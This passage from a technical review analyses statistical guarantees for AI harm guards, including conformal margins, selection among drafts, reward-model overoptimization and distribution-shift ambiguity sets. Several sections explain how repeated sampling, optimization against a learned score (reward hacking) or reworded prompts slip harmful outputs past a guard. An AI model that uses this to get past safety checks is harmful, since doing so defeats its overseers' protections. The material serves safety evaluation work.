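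The guarantees also hold only if new outputs resemble the calibration data. Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used it on another in 16 experiments, and the released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each output also failed in 14. In a separate test with a gradual change, this method reduced violations from 15 of 25 combinations to one. This is hard to interpret because the printed update rule has the wrong sign and lowers the threshold after errors, which would release more outputs.

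A third method, which continually monitors the error rate, had no violations in the same 16 experiments. It requires labels showing whether outputs were wrong, for withheld outputs as well as released ones. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on what it releases, and the data can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target. A chatbot operator would therefore have to label some blocked drafts too.

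*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a similar monitor for a model that an organization keeps updating, such as a hospital's question-answering system. An automatic verifier judges every output. With high probability, the guarantee holds at every moment for that one system's released outputs, but it allows an excess over the target that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N releases. For N = 10,000, 1/√N is one percentage point, which is twice the target in the running example.

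Khosravi and Huo also prove a lower limit on the data that any such method needs. By this limit, telling a residual risk of 0.21% from one of 0.5% in the running example takes an average of at least 2,500 labelled releases at 95% confidence. The fixed test of 3,000 drafts described earlier is therefore not especially wasteful.

### Certifying one prompt at a time

All of these methods share one labelled sample across many prompts, whereas Mohandas's chance-constrained inference, described in the previous section, tests each prompt separately. After n replies, it calculates the share that the automatic verifier has marked as wrong, along with a radius:

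radius = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, the true error rate should stay within this radius of the measured share for every n at once, with 95% probability, so the system can check after each reply without the repeated-testing problem. The verdict is "feasible" if the measured share plus the radius is at or below the limit, and "infeasible" if the share minus the radius is above the limit. If neither happens within 40 replies, the verdict is "undecided".

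Mohandas reports the following results for a limit of 40%. The last column is recalculated from the formula, assuming the quickest possible route to each verdict, with every reply correct for "feasible" and wrong for "infeasible".

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Undecided | Average replies sampled, as reported | Fewest possible under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.3 | 17 |
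| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.7 | 12 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.1 | 7 |

The reported averages for easy and hard questions are both too low for the printed formula, which still gives a radius of 0.407 after 16 correct replies. Even Hoeffding's ordinary bound, which assumes a sample size chosen in advance, would need ten correct replies to certify an easy question. Either the experiments used a different rule or the reported averages are wrong, so the results don't show that the stated 95% guarantee held.

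The formula is also unusable at the limits that matter for safety. A "feasible" verdict at a 1% limit would require about 32,300 replies to each prompt, all of them correct. With the budget of 40 replies, the formula could never return that verdict for a limit below about 26%.

Very little of this data is necessary. For the same 1% limit, the zero-failure rule needs 299 correct replies, and Hoeffding's bound needs about 15,000 at a fixed sample size, or roughly double that if the test can stop at any time. A betting test can also stop at any time and could finish after about 600 correct replies. That is still far too many to generate before answering one question. An operator can instead label a calibration set once and use it for every prompt, but the guarantee then holds only across prompts as a whole.

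## Does the guarantee hold for outputs that were chosen with the same score?

A conformal margin covers a new draft picked at random, but many systems generate several drafts and return the best one that passes, or keep generating until one passes. Both procedures favour drafts whose harm the guard has underestimated, because a draft over the limit can pass only if its score is too low.

Suppose a chatbot writes sixteen drafts for one prompt. All of them lie just over the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is:

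1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

When every draft for a prompt breaks the harm limit, a guard that catches 95% of them will still probably miss one if the system keeps trying until a draft passes. The chance that the system releases a harmful draft reaches 90% after 45 drafts.

If the guard always passed or blocked all sixteen drafts together, because they shared the phrases that cause its errors, the chance of a release would stay at 5%.

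### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

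For harm scores, the curse makes the chosen score too low instead of too high, because the system picks the lowest one. If sixteen drafts are equally harmful and the guard's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest score is on average 0.035 below the true value. The margin calculated earlier for errors of this size and a 5% risk level was 0.033, so the average error in the chosen draft's score is larger than the margin.

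The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best option then tends to be the one chosen. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.00, which understated the problem.

None of this makes the lowest-scoring draft a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the decision can be sound while the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimate with Bayesian methods, which pull each score towards the average. If true harm and the guard's errors are both normally distributed, the corrected value is:

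expected true harm = m + (s − m) × v/(v + σ²)

Here s is the score, m is the average harm of all drafts, v is the variance of true harm between drafts, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the score. If the average is 0.10 and both standard deviations are 0.02, a draft that scores 0.04 has an expected harm of 0.07. The correction remains valid however many drafts the system chose from, if the assumed distributions are right. This is doubtful for guards, because their errors can be far from normal.

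### Searching with a learned constraint

Engineers face a more extreme version of this problem when they have no formula for a constraint. They train a model to predict whether a design meets the constraint, then use a solver to find the cheapest design the model accepts. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines constraint learning as embedding a machine learning model in an optimization model in this way. The solver searches a range of designs instead of sixteen drafts, so it is very good at finding designs that the model wrongly accepts.

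Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, proposed a conformal method for this problem, called C-MICL. One of their examples is a reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen. The solver chooses five quantities, such as the temperature and the length of the tube, to minimize cost while producing at least 50 units of benzene. A design that truly meets this requirement is *feasible*. The method works as follows:

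1. Train one model to predict the benzene output of a design, and a second to predict the size of the first model's error.
2. For each design in a calibration set, divide the actual error by the predicted error. Rank these ratios and take the one that covers 90% of new random designs.
3. Multiply this ratio by the predicted error to get a margin for each design. Accept a design only if its predicted output minus its margin is at least 50.

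If the ratio is 1.8, a design with a predicted output of 56 and a predicted error of 4 fails, because 56 − 7.2 is 48.8. The same design would pass if its predicted error were 2. The margin is therefore wide only where the predicted error is large.

The main alternative was W-MICL, an ensemble method that Maragno and colleagues had developed. It trains several models on resampled data and accepts a design if a set share of them, such as 90%, accept it. The method has no formal guarantee, and the optimization problem grows with every model added.

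Ovalle and colleagues solved the reactor problem for 100 random sets of costs. With each of four types of model, at least 90% of the designs that C-MICL returned were feasible. No single model without a margin reached 90%, and among the ensembles, only those made of neural networks came close. C-MICL's designs cost about 7% more than those of the rival methods, but it found them roughly a hundred times faster than the ensembles. It was also the only method to reach 90% on a second problem, designing a cheap food basket that people would find palatable. No formula for palatability exists, so the researchers treated a larger neural network's predictions as the true values.

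The guarantee behind these results assumes that, among truly feasible designs and separately among infeasible ones, those that pass the check are just as likely as those that fail to have an interval (the prediction plus or minus its margin) that contains the true output.

The proof assumes that, among infeasible designs that pass, the intervals contain the true output at least 90% of the time. This can't be true if any infeasible designs pass. A design passes only if its whole interval lies at or above 50, so if a design that really produces 45 units passes, its interval can't contain 45. The same reasoning applies to every infeasible design that passes, so their intervals never contain the true output. The assumption can hold if no infeasible design ever passes, but then nobody would need the guarantee.

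Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the accepted designs lie mostly where coverage is poor, but they consider some assumption of this kind unavoidable. They checked it on 1,000 random designs, and the intervals contained the true output for 89% of infeasible designs and 95% of feasible ones. This confirms coverage for random designs, but not for designs that a solver picks. The better evidence for C-MICL is that the 100 designs it returned met the target, although this shows only that it worked for costs like the ones tested.

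### A counterexample on the unit square

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple example to prove that coverage of random points does not bound the *selected risk*, the probability that the chosen decision breaks the true limit.

A decision is a point in a square, with coordinates u and v between 0 and 1. The true rule is that u + v must be at most 1. The learned rule ignores u and requires only that v be at most 1, so it underestimates the true sum by u. For random points, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of them. With this margin, the check accepts any point where v is at most 0.1.

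Now a solver looks for the best point that passes. Every user wants v as large as possible, so the solver always sets v to 0.1. Some users also prefer a small u and others a large one, so the solver sets u to 0 or 1.

| Random points covered | Largest v accepted | Sum if the user prefers a small u | Sum if the user prefers a large u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 (allowed) | 1.10 (breaks the limit) |
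| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 (allowed) | 1.01 (breaks the limit) |

If 30% of users prefer a large u, 30% of the returned points break the limit. With the same margin, this selected risk is 0% if nobody prefers a large u and 100% if everybody does. By contrast, only 0.5% of random points both pass the check and break the limit. Increasing the coverage to 99% makes each violation smaller but doesn't change the selected risk.

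A guard could fail in the same way if it detected explicit instructions (v) but not harm conveyed by hints (u). A system that searched for the most helpful reply that passes the guard would then choose hints whenever they made the reply more helpful for the user's request.

### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

When calibration data differ from the cases in use, statisticians often weight each calibration example by how much more likely it is in use than in the calibration set. For example, if long drafts are twice as common in use, each long draft in the calibration set counts double.

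In the square, every returned point lies exactly on the line where v is 0.1. A random point has zero probability of landing on that line, so the calibration set contains no such points to reweight, and the ratio of probabilities doesn't exist. Thind and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every calibration set if the errors vary continuously, the correction to the margin doesn't depend on the calibration data, and the solver stops exactly at the learned limit for at least some objectives. An objective is the quantity that a particular user wants to minimize. In one of their studies, the solver stopped exactly at the limit for 64% of objectives on the methane reactor and 70% on a simulated chemical plant called Williams–Otto.

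### How much coverage is lost in practice

Thind and colleagues measured the loss by testing the same margins on random inputs and on decisions returned by a solver. In 30 runs on the reactor and the chemical plant, with a coverage target of 90%, the margins covered between 89.5% and 99% of random inputs. For returned decisions, coverage fell below 90% in 26 runs and was only 17% in the worst. An uncovered decision doesn't always break the limit, because it may have had room to spare. But when the solver stops exactly at the learned limit, every uncovered decision is a violation.

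Most of the loss in coverage came from the solver's search rather than from the models being less accurate near the limit. To separate the two, the researchers drew random points that lay as close to the limit as the returned decisions. In almost every run, the margins covered a larger share of these points than of the returned decisions, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In another test, they added a penalty that pulled the solver towards a safe point. With the strongest penalty, coverage of returned decisions rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

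A separate experiment added a water network in Hanoi to the test problems. Depending on the problem, 37% to 51% of returned decisions broke the true limit with no margin, and 35% to 49% did with a 90% conformal margin. An operator could try a much stricter margin. On the reactor, a 99% margin covered every decision returned with one model but made the results 20% to 26% worse on cost. With a neural network, coverage still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of the target.

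### Certifying the decisions that the solver returns

*Selected-Risk Calibration* (SRC) tests a margin on the solver's own decisions. The user needs a supply of typical objectives and some way to find out whether a decision truly meets the constraint, such as a slow but accurate simulator. For each level of cost that the user might accept, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take five types of margin, ranging from a constant to one proportional to the model's estimated error. Adjust the size of each until the returned decisions have the target cost on average.
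2. Solve 300 new objectives with each type, check all the returned decisions with the simulator, and keep the type with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, solve another 300 new objectives with it, and count the violations. If the solver finds no decision, that also counts as a violation.
4. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the selected risk, and certify the margin if the bound is at or below the target.

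For each cost level, step 2 requires 1,500 simulator checks and step 3 requires 300, for a total of 1,800 true evaluations. Step 3 needs new objectives because the winner in step 2 may have won by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again.

Thind and colleagues set a target of 12% and tested 40 margins. To be 95% confident in all 40 certificates together, they allowed each one a 0.125% chance of being wrong. A margin then passes if it has at most 19 violations in 300, or 6.3%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model's errors or how the solver works.

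The researchers certified 28 of the 40 margins and tested 30 of them, 22 certified and eight uncertified, on another 200 objectives each. None of the certified margins broke the limit in more than 5% of cases, while the uncertified ones broke it in 13% to 20%, so on this evidence the procedure separated good margins from bad ones well. When the researchers repeated the certification with new objectives, only one decision changed, for a margin that had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. Its violation rate over all the tests was 7%, which suggests that the procedure can reject an acceptable margin. A margin with a true rate of 7% would fail certification about six times in ten.

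The researchers also fitted a more flexible correction to errors at returned decisions and compared it with other methods, with every method set to the same cost as C-MICL. They did not certify any margins in this comparison. The table gives the share of returned decisions that broke the true limit. Some of the averages may cover fewer than five runs.

| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
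|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL retrained with the same extra points | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| W-MICL ensemble | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

Across all cost levels, the fitted correction did at least as well as its rivals in 57 of 62 comparisons. C-MICL's figure on the reactor was 33%, whereas Ovalle and colleagues found at most 10% on the same reactor. Thind and colleagues used different models and harder objectives, including some that steer the solver towards designs whose true value the model had underestimated most. C-MICL's success therefore depended on the objectives its users set, as the example of the square would suggest.

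SRC has several limits of its own:

- The certificate covers the mix of objectives in the test. Thind and colleagues used five types in equal numbers, so an overall risk of 12% could in principle come from a single type with a risk of 60%.
- If a tenth of future objectives come from a new source, the bound of 12% rises to 22%.
- A different solver, or the same solver with different starting points, can return different decisions and needs a new certificate.
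- If no margin passes, the user has no certified decision rule at all.
- The experiments used only models trained to err on the side of caution, so SRC may certify fewer margins with other models.

### Choosing one of n drafts

A chatbot that samples n drafts and picks one is easier to analyse than a solver. The ratio of a draft's probability after selection to its probability before, which didn't exist for the square, exists here and is at most n.

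The system can release a harmful draft only if at least one of the n drafts is harmful and passes the check. The probability of that is at most n times the probability for a single draft. In the running example, 0.2% of drafts are harmful and pass the check, so with sixteen drafts per prompt, the probability of releasing a harmful one is at most 16 × 0.2% = 3.2%. This limit holds however the system chooses among the drafts, whether or not their errors are related.

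The actual risk could be anywhere up to that cap:

- If the drafts are independent and the system always prefers a harmful draft that passes, the risk is 3.15%. This could happen if it picks the most helpful draft and counts full compliance with a harmful request as helpful.
- If the choice among passing drafts has nothing to do with harm, the risk stays near 0.2%.
- If all the bad drafts come from 0.2% of prompts, and those prompts produce nothing else, the risk is exactly 0.2%, because choosing among sixteen bad drafts makes no difference.

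An operator who relies on the cap needs a guard that misses very few harmful drafts. Keeping bad releases below 0.5% with sixteen drafts requires that at most 0.031% of individual drafts be harmful and still pass the guard. If 2% of drafts are harmful, the guard can miss only about 1.6% of them, whereas the lowest miss rate in the earlier comparison of guards was 4.5%.

### Training against the score

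Developers also use learned scores to train the chatbot itself. In Safe RLHF (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), one model learns from people's judgements to score helpfulness, and a cost model learns to score harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the training goal as maximizing average helpfulness while keeping the average cost score at or below a limit. Training is therefore a search under a learned constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit on the learned score.

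Choosing the best of n drafts makes any reply at most n times as likely, but training has no such cap and can turn a one-in-a-million reply into the usual one. Developers often limit how far training moves a model by penalizing its *KL divergence* from the original, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a formula that gives a divergence of ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.83, for choosing the best of sixteen drafts. A trained model with the same divergence could produce bad replies about 40% of the time, even if the original's rate was only 0.2%. The best-of-sixteen system can't exceed 3.2%, because selection limits the increase for every reply, whereas the KL penalty limits only an average.

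Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system pushes a learned score too far. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used these to pick the best of n replies or to train a language model. As they searched harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed this curve:

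R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. In their training runs, a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement over stopping earlier.

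Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call a rise followed by a fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising, to keep falling, or to fall first and then rise. Their method for stopping at the peak still needs some replies labelled with their true scores.

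Training the score on more data helps only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, used to train the smaller reward models. The highest true reward a system could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with log M.

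These experiments measured the quality of replies and didn't test whether they broke a limit on harm. The same mechanism should affect a cost model, since training rewards any reply that the cost model scores too low. We can be less certain how fast the errors would grow, because harmful replies are rare and a cost model's training data may include few of them.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Testing the complete system's final outputs solves the problem for all these kinds of search. For the chatbot with sixteen drafts, the operator takes a random sample of real prompts, runs the full procedure on each, and has reviewers label the reply it returns. If the sample contains 598 replies and all are harmless, the zero-failure rule again supports the 0.5% target, regardless of how the system chose them.

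Testing the complete system also takes far fewer labels than relying on the n-fold cap. To show that at most 0.031% of single drafts are harmful and pass, the operator would have to generate about 9,600 drafts, label the 8,900 or so that pass, and find no harmful ones. Testing the complete system requires almost the same number of drafts (598 × 16 = 9,568) but only 598 labels.

The result applies only to the system tested. If the operator changes the guard, the chatbot, the number of drafts or the rule for choosing among them, they have to start the test again. Testing many settings also requires more replies per setting. With 40 settings and the same overall confidence that Thind and colleagues required, each setting would need 1,334 harmless replies instead of 598. Users add another form of selection when they search for wordings that the guard scores too low, and a test on ordinary traffic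 covers this only to the extent that users were already doing it.

The operator also has to keep the test prompts out of development. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen questions, and with 256 the gap was 1 to 5 points. An operator who keeps adjusting a guard until it passes the same test will overestimate its safety in the same way.

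Comparing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a target of 0.5%, the final test therefore needs far more than 64 prompts, all of them new.

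## What do ambiguity sets add when outputs in use differ from those tested?

The guarantees described so far assume that outputs in use come from the same source as the test data, and they usually fail when that assumption is false. When Kotte moved 16 thresholds from one dataset to another, 14 failed to meet their target. To allow for such changes in advance, the operator can define an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution of outputs that seems possible, and require the check to work under all of them.

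Write t for true harm, L for the limit, α for the risk level and Q for a distribution in the set. The requirement is:

the largest value of Q(t > L), over every Q in the set, is at most α

This is a *distributionally robust chance constraint*. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) imposes one on simulated vehicles, requiring the probability of staying safe to be high enough under the worst distribution in the set. Robust optimization protects against every value in an uncertainty set, whereas this constraint uses a set of distributions and allows the limit to be broken with probability up to α under each one.

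Most ambiguity sets have a centre, usually the tested distribution, and a radius that limits how far other distributions in the set may be from it. The operator has to choose both the radius and how to measure distance, and different measures allow very different changes.

### Only the mean and variance are known

The simplest set has no radius. It contains every distribution of errors with a given mean and variance, whatever its shape.

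For the check on a single harm score, suppose the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ. A classical inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, says that an error exceeds kσ with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to α gives the margin:

margin = σ × √((1 − α)/α)

The table uses σ = 0.02 and the limit of 0.10 from the earlier example with normal errors.

| Risk level | Margin if errors are normal | Margin if only mean and variance are known | Highest score accepted in the second case |
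|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.033 | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.199 | none |
| 0.1% | 0.062 | 0.632 | none |

At a risk level of 0.1%, the margin exceeds even a limit of 0.5, so no draft passes. Knowing that harm can't be negative helps very little. If scores are right on average, a draft with score s has at most an s/0.10 chance of exceeding the limit of 0.10, so only drafts scoring 0.0001 or less pass at the 0.1% level.

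At the 5% level, the distribution that forces such a wide margin has an error of 0.087 in one draft in 20 and −0.005 in all the others. A guard that is nearly right most of the time and badly wrong occasionally has errors of roughly this kind, so the distribution could arise in practice.

Limiting the severity of violations as well requires nothing extra here, because the average of the worst 5% of errors is also at most 0.087. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses this ambiguity set to verify neural networks whose inputs have a known mean and covariance. The calculation involves a matrix with one row for each input and neuron, plus one extra row. The paper's examples are small control and classification problems.

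This set allows for an unknown shape of the error distribution, but not for a change in its mean or variance. If a new chatbot makes the guard score every draft 0.03 too low, the margin has to grow by 0.03, and we couldn't learn that from the old data.

### Replacing some drafts, or reweighting them

In the running example, 0.2% of drafts are harmful and pass the check. Three common ways of measuring distance put different limits on how far that share can rise.

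*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A radius of 0.01 allows 1% of drafts to be replaced with anything. In the worst case, every replacement is harmful and passes, so the share of drafts that are harmful and pass rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the same measure that developers use to limit how far training moves a model. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show that for limits on a single quantity the search over all distributions reduces to a problem with two outcomes. If p is the tested share and r is the radius, the worst case is the larger value of q that solves:

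q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

With p = 0.002 and r = 0.01, q is about 0.011.

An ambiguity set with a *bounded density ratio* contains every distribution in which no draft is more than B times as likely as in the test. The share of harmful drafts in use can therefore be at most B times the tested share. Conditional value-at-risk at a 5% level uses this set with B = 20, because it averages over only the worst 5% of cases. Choosing the best of n drafts is also covered, with B = n.

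| Distance | Radius | Worst share that is harmful and passes | Radius that uses up a budget of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.0016 |
| Density ratio | 2 | 0.4% | 2.5 |

The last column, the most useful one for an operator, shows that a 0.5% budget holds if up to three drafts in every thousand are replaced. (If the budget applies only to released drafts, the radius is 0.0027.) An operator who can't rule out three users in a thousand trying a new trick can't use total variation to support the 0.5% target.

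The same radius allows different changes in probability depending on how distance is measured. With a radius of 0.01, a probability of 50% can rise only to 51% under total variation, but to about 57% under KL divergence. KL divergence limits changes in the probability of rare events more tightly than of common ones, which is why the two worst cases in the table look so similar.

A shift with a known cause shows how far the bound from each distance exceeds the true rate. In the earlier two-language example, the violation rate was 0.2% in English and 6% in another language that made up 5% of prompts, for an average of 0.49%. If the second language grows to 10% of prompts and nothing else changes, the true rate rises to 0.78%. An operator who knew only the exact distance between the old and new traffic would calculate the following bounds.

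| What the operator knows | Size of the shift | Upper bound on the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2 | 0.98% |
| KL divergence | 0.021 | 2.5% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Both groups' rates and new shares | | 0.78% |

Apart from the last row, the density ratio does best, because the change reweights prompts that the test included. The last row does better still and needs no ambiguity set, only separate labelled samples for the two languages. An ambiguity set is for changes that nobody has broken down into groups.

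### Outputs that never appeared in testing

If 1% of prompts arrive in a third language that the test left out, total variation still limits the rise in the rate to at most one percentage point. KL divergence gives no limit because it includes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and the old one is zero. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) notes that a divergence of this family is infinite when the possible outcomes differ. A KL set with any finite radius therefore excludes every distribution that includes the third language, as does a set with a bounded density ratio.

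If reviewers find no harmful drafts among those released and the operator puts p = 0 into the KL formula, the worst case is zero however large the radius. The operator should instead use the upper confidence bound, which is 0.5% after 598 clean drafts, but this already uses up the budget and leaves no room for any shift.

Almost every new reply is a string that the test set doesn't contain, so a KL set centred on the tested strings would cover almost no new replies. Cauchois and colleagues avoid this problem by centring the set on the population that the calibration data came from and by working with scores. The scores can shift at most as much as the texts do, so a set that is large enough for the texts is also large enough for the scores.

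Reversing the KL divergence also admits new outputs. For the third language, the divergence of the new traffic from the old is infinite, but the divergence of the old traffic from the new is only about 0.01. With the reversed version, a radius of 0.01 raises the worst case in the running example from 1.1% to 1.6%. In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) use the reversed divergence and search for the worst distribution among those a diffusion model (a type of generative model) can produce. They aim to predict how much computing power a language-model service will need, where a shortage makes replies slow rather than harmful.

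### What a bounded density ratio costs in data

An operator can easily meet a limit on errors by refusing almost everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore study an operator who promises to answer at least a stated share of new traffic and to keep the share of wrong answers below a limit. They assume that the density ratio is at most B and that the chance of a wrong answer to any given question stays the same. The operator has labelled examples from the old traffic and unlabelled examples from the new.

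The guarantee on errors depends on labelled examples, and the guarantee on how much traffic the system answers depends on unlabelled ones. The number of examples needed rises steeply near the limit of what is possible. In a simulation, halving the distance to that limit required about four times as many labels.

The paper's negative result matters more for a guardrail. If the operator knows B but not how much more likely each kind of question has become, no procedure can achieve these rates for every shift the set allows, however large the sample. The operator has to add structure, such as by dividing questions into fixed groups and estimating one weight for each.

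In an audit of 1,024 combinations of settings, the method certified 583 with the true weights but only eight with estimated weights. Neither version certified a combination that broke its limits. A baseline that guarded against a whole set of distributions certified none. In a test on real questions, the method was calibrated on one reading-comprehension dataset (SQuAD) and used on another (NewsQA), and it certified nothing.

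### How a Wasserstein radius becomes a margin

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the version that Cherenson and colleagues use, no piece of probability may move further than the radius. A distribution in the ambiguity set can therefore contain outputs that never appeared in testing, as long as each lies within that radius of one that did.

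The radius r can be converted into a margin on the harm limit L. Suppose every draft in use is within distance r of a tested draft, and true harm changes by at most K per unit of distance (K is called a *Lipschitz constant*). The harm of a draft in use is then at most Kr above that of the nearby tested draft. If the operator counts a tested draft as a failure whenever its harm is above L − Kr instead of L, the resulting failure rate is an upper bound for every distribution in the set. With L = 0.5, K = 2 and r = 0.05, every tested draft with harm above 0.4 counts as a failure.

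Cherenson and colleagues prove this result and build a safety filter on it. A fast controller drives the vehicle, and the filter determines how long that controller can stay in charge before a cautious backup must take over. For each possible switching time, the filter simulates up to 1,000 futures and counts those that come within the margin of an unsafe state. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and picks the latest switching time whose bound is low enough. On the simulated racing car, K was 2 and the radius 0.25, so the filter kept the car an extra half metre from the edge of the track.

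| Simulated system | Runs without a violation: comparison | Runs without a violation: with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle avoiding obstacles | 4% to 28% (four other methods) | 96% |
| Racing car with realistic noise | 76% (controller alone) | 92% |
| F-16 in a canyon | 40% (controller alone) | 88% |

The filter clearly helps, but the jet failed in 12% of flights, more than the allowed failure probability of 5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee applies to each decision rather than to a whole flight, and it requires a backup controller that has been proven safe. For the car and the jet, the researchers designed the backup by hand and couldn't verify it.

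The radius was also easier to know than it would be for a chatbot. In the simple vehicle tests, the researchers created the shift themselves by moving each noise sample by exactly the radius, so the true distribution had to lie inside the ambiguity set. The paper assumes the radius is known and suggests treating it as a tuning parameter when it isn't.

### What would distance between two texts mean?

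Unlike with a vehicle, distance between texts has no obvious meaning, and a small change can have a large effect. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" is a warning, but removing "never" turns it into a dangerous instruction. If distance counts changed words, a single word can raise harm from 0 to 1, so K is 1. A radius of one word then requires a margin of 1, and no draft passes.

Measuring distance in a language model's internal representation doesn't remove the problem, because texts with different meanings can lie close together there, as the work on the embedding gap showed. The operator would also need a value of K for true harm, and could estimate it only from labelled pairs of neighbouring texts.

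Measuring distance on the guard's scores is more workable. Suppose an operator believes that rewording can lower a harmful draft's score by at most 0.1. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, every harmful draft now scoring below 0.6 gets through in the worst case. If 75 of the 300 harmful drafts in the bin from 0.5 to 0.9 score below 0.6, harmful releases rise from 200 to 275 per 100,000 drafts. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would prevent this increase. This is an ordinary worst-case margin, and its only new assumption is the figure of 0.1, which a team could test by having people or models reword harmful drafts. The set does not cover a persistent attacker who finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.3.

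### Conformal margins with a built-in ambiguity set

The earlier conformal example had a limit of 0.5 and a margin of 0.12, the 95th of 99 ranked errors. Two methods widen such a margin to cover a whole ambiguity set.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine small changes to every case with the replacement of a few. Their set has two radii. Every error may grow by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way. They prove that the worst-case margin has a simple form:

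robust margin = (ordinary margin at coverage 1 − α + ρ) + ε

With ε = 0.03 and ρ = 2%, the coverage needed rises from 95% to 97%, so the operator uses the 97th error instead of the 95th. If that error is 0.16, the margin becomes 0.19 and the check releases drafts that score below 0.31.

If an operator keeps the old margin, the same result gives coverage equal to the share of errors below 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, minus 2 percentage points. If 92% of errors are below 0.09, coverage could fall from 95% to 90%.

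The share ρ of cases that can change in any way has to be smaller than the risk level. If both are 5%, no finite margin is enough. At a risk level of 0.5%, the method works only if fewer than one draft in 200 is replaced, so it can protect a strict target against only a very small amount of new behaviour.

Aolaritei and colleagues define the shift on the data and carry it over to the errors, which requires the error to be a Lipschitz function of the data. They state that any continuous function on a closed and bounded region meets this condition, but the square root is a counterexample, since it is continuous from 0 to 1 and its slope grows without bound near zero. An operator who sets ε directly on the errors doesn't need the condition. The paper's experiments use images, including wildlife photographs with real shifts. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same rule to safe planning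 in changing environments.

Cauchois and colleagues build their ambiguity set from KL divergence or a related measure. The robust margin is then an ordinary margin at a stricter level, given by the two-outcome formula. For a risk level of 5% and a radius of 0.01, the stricter level is 2.5%, so the operator uses the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. Lower risk levels require many more calibration drafts. For a risk level of 0.5% and the same radius, the ordinary level must be about 0.026%, which raises the minimum number of drafts from 199 to about 3,800.

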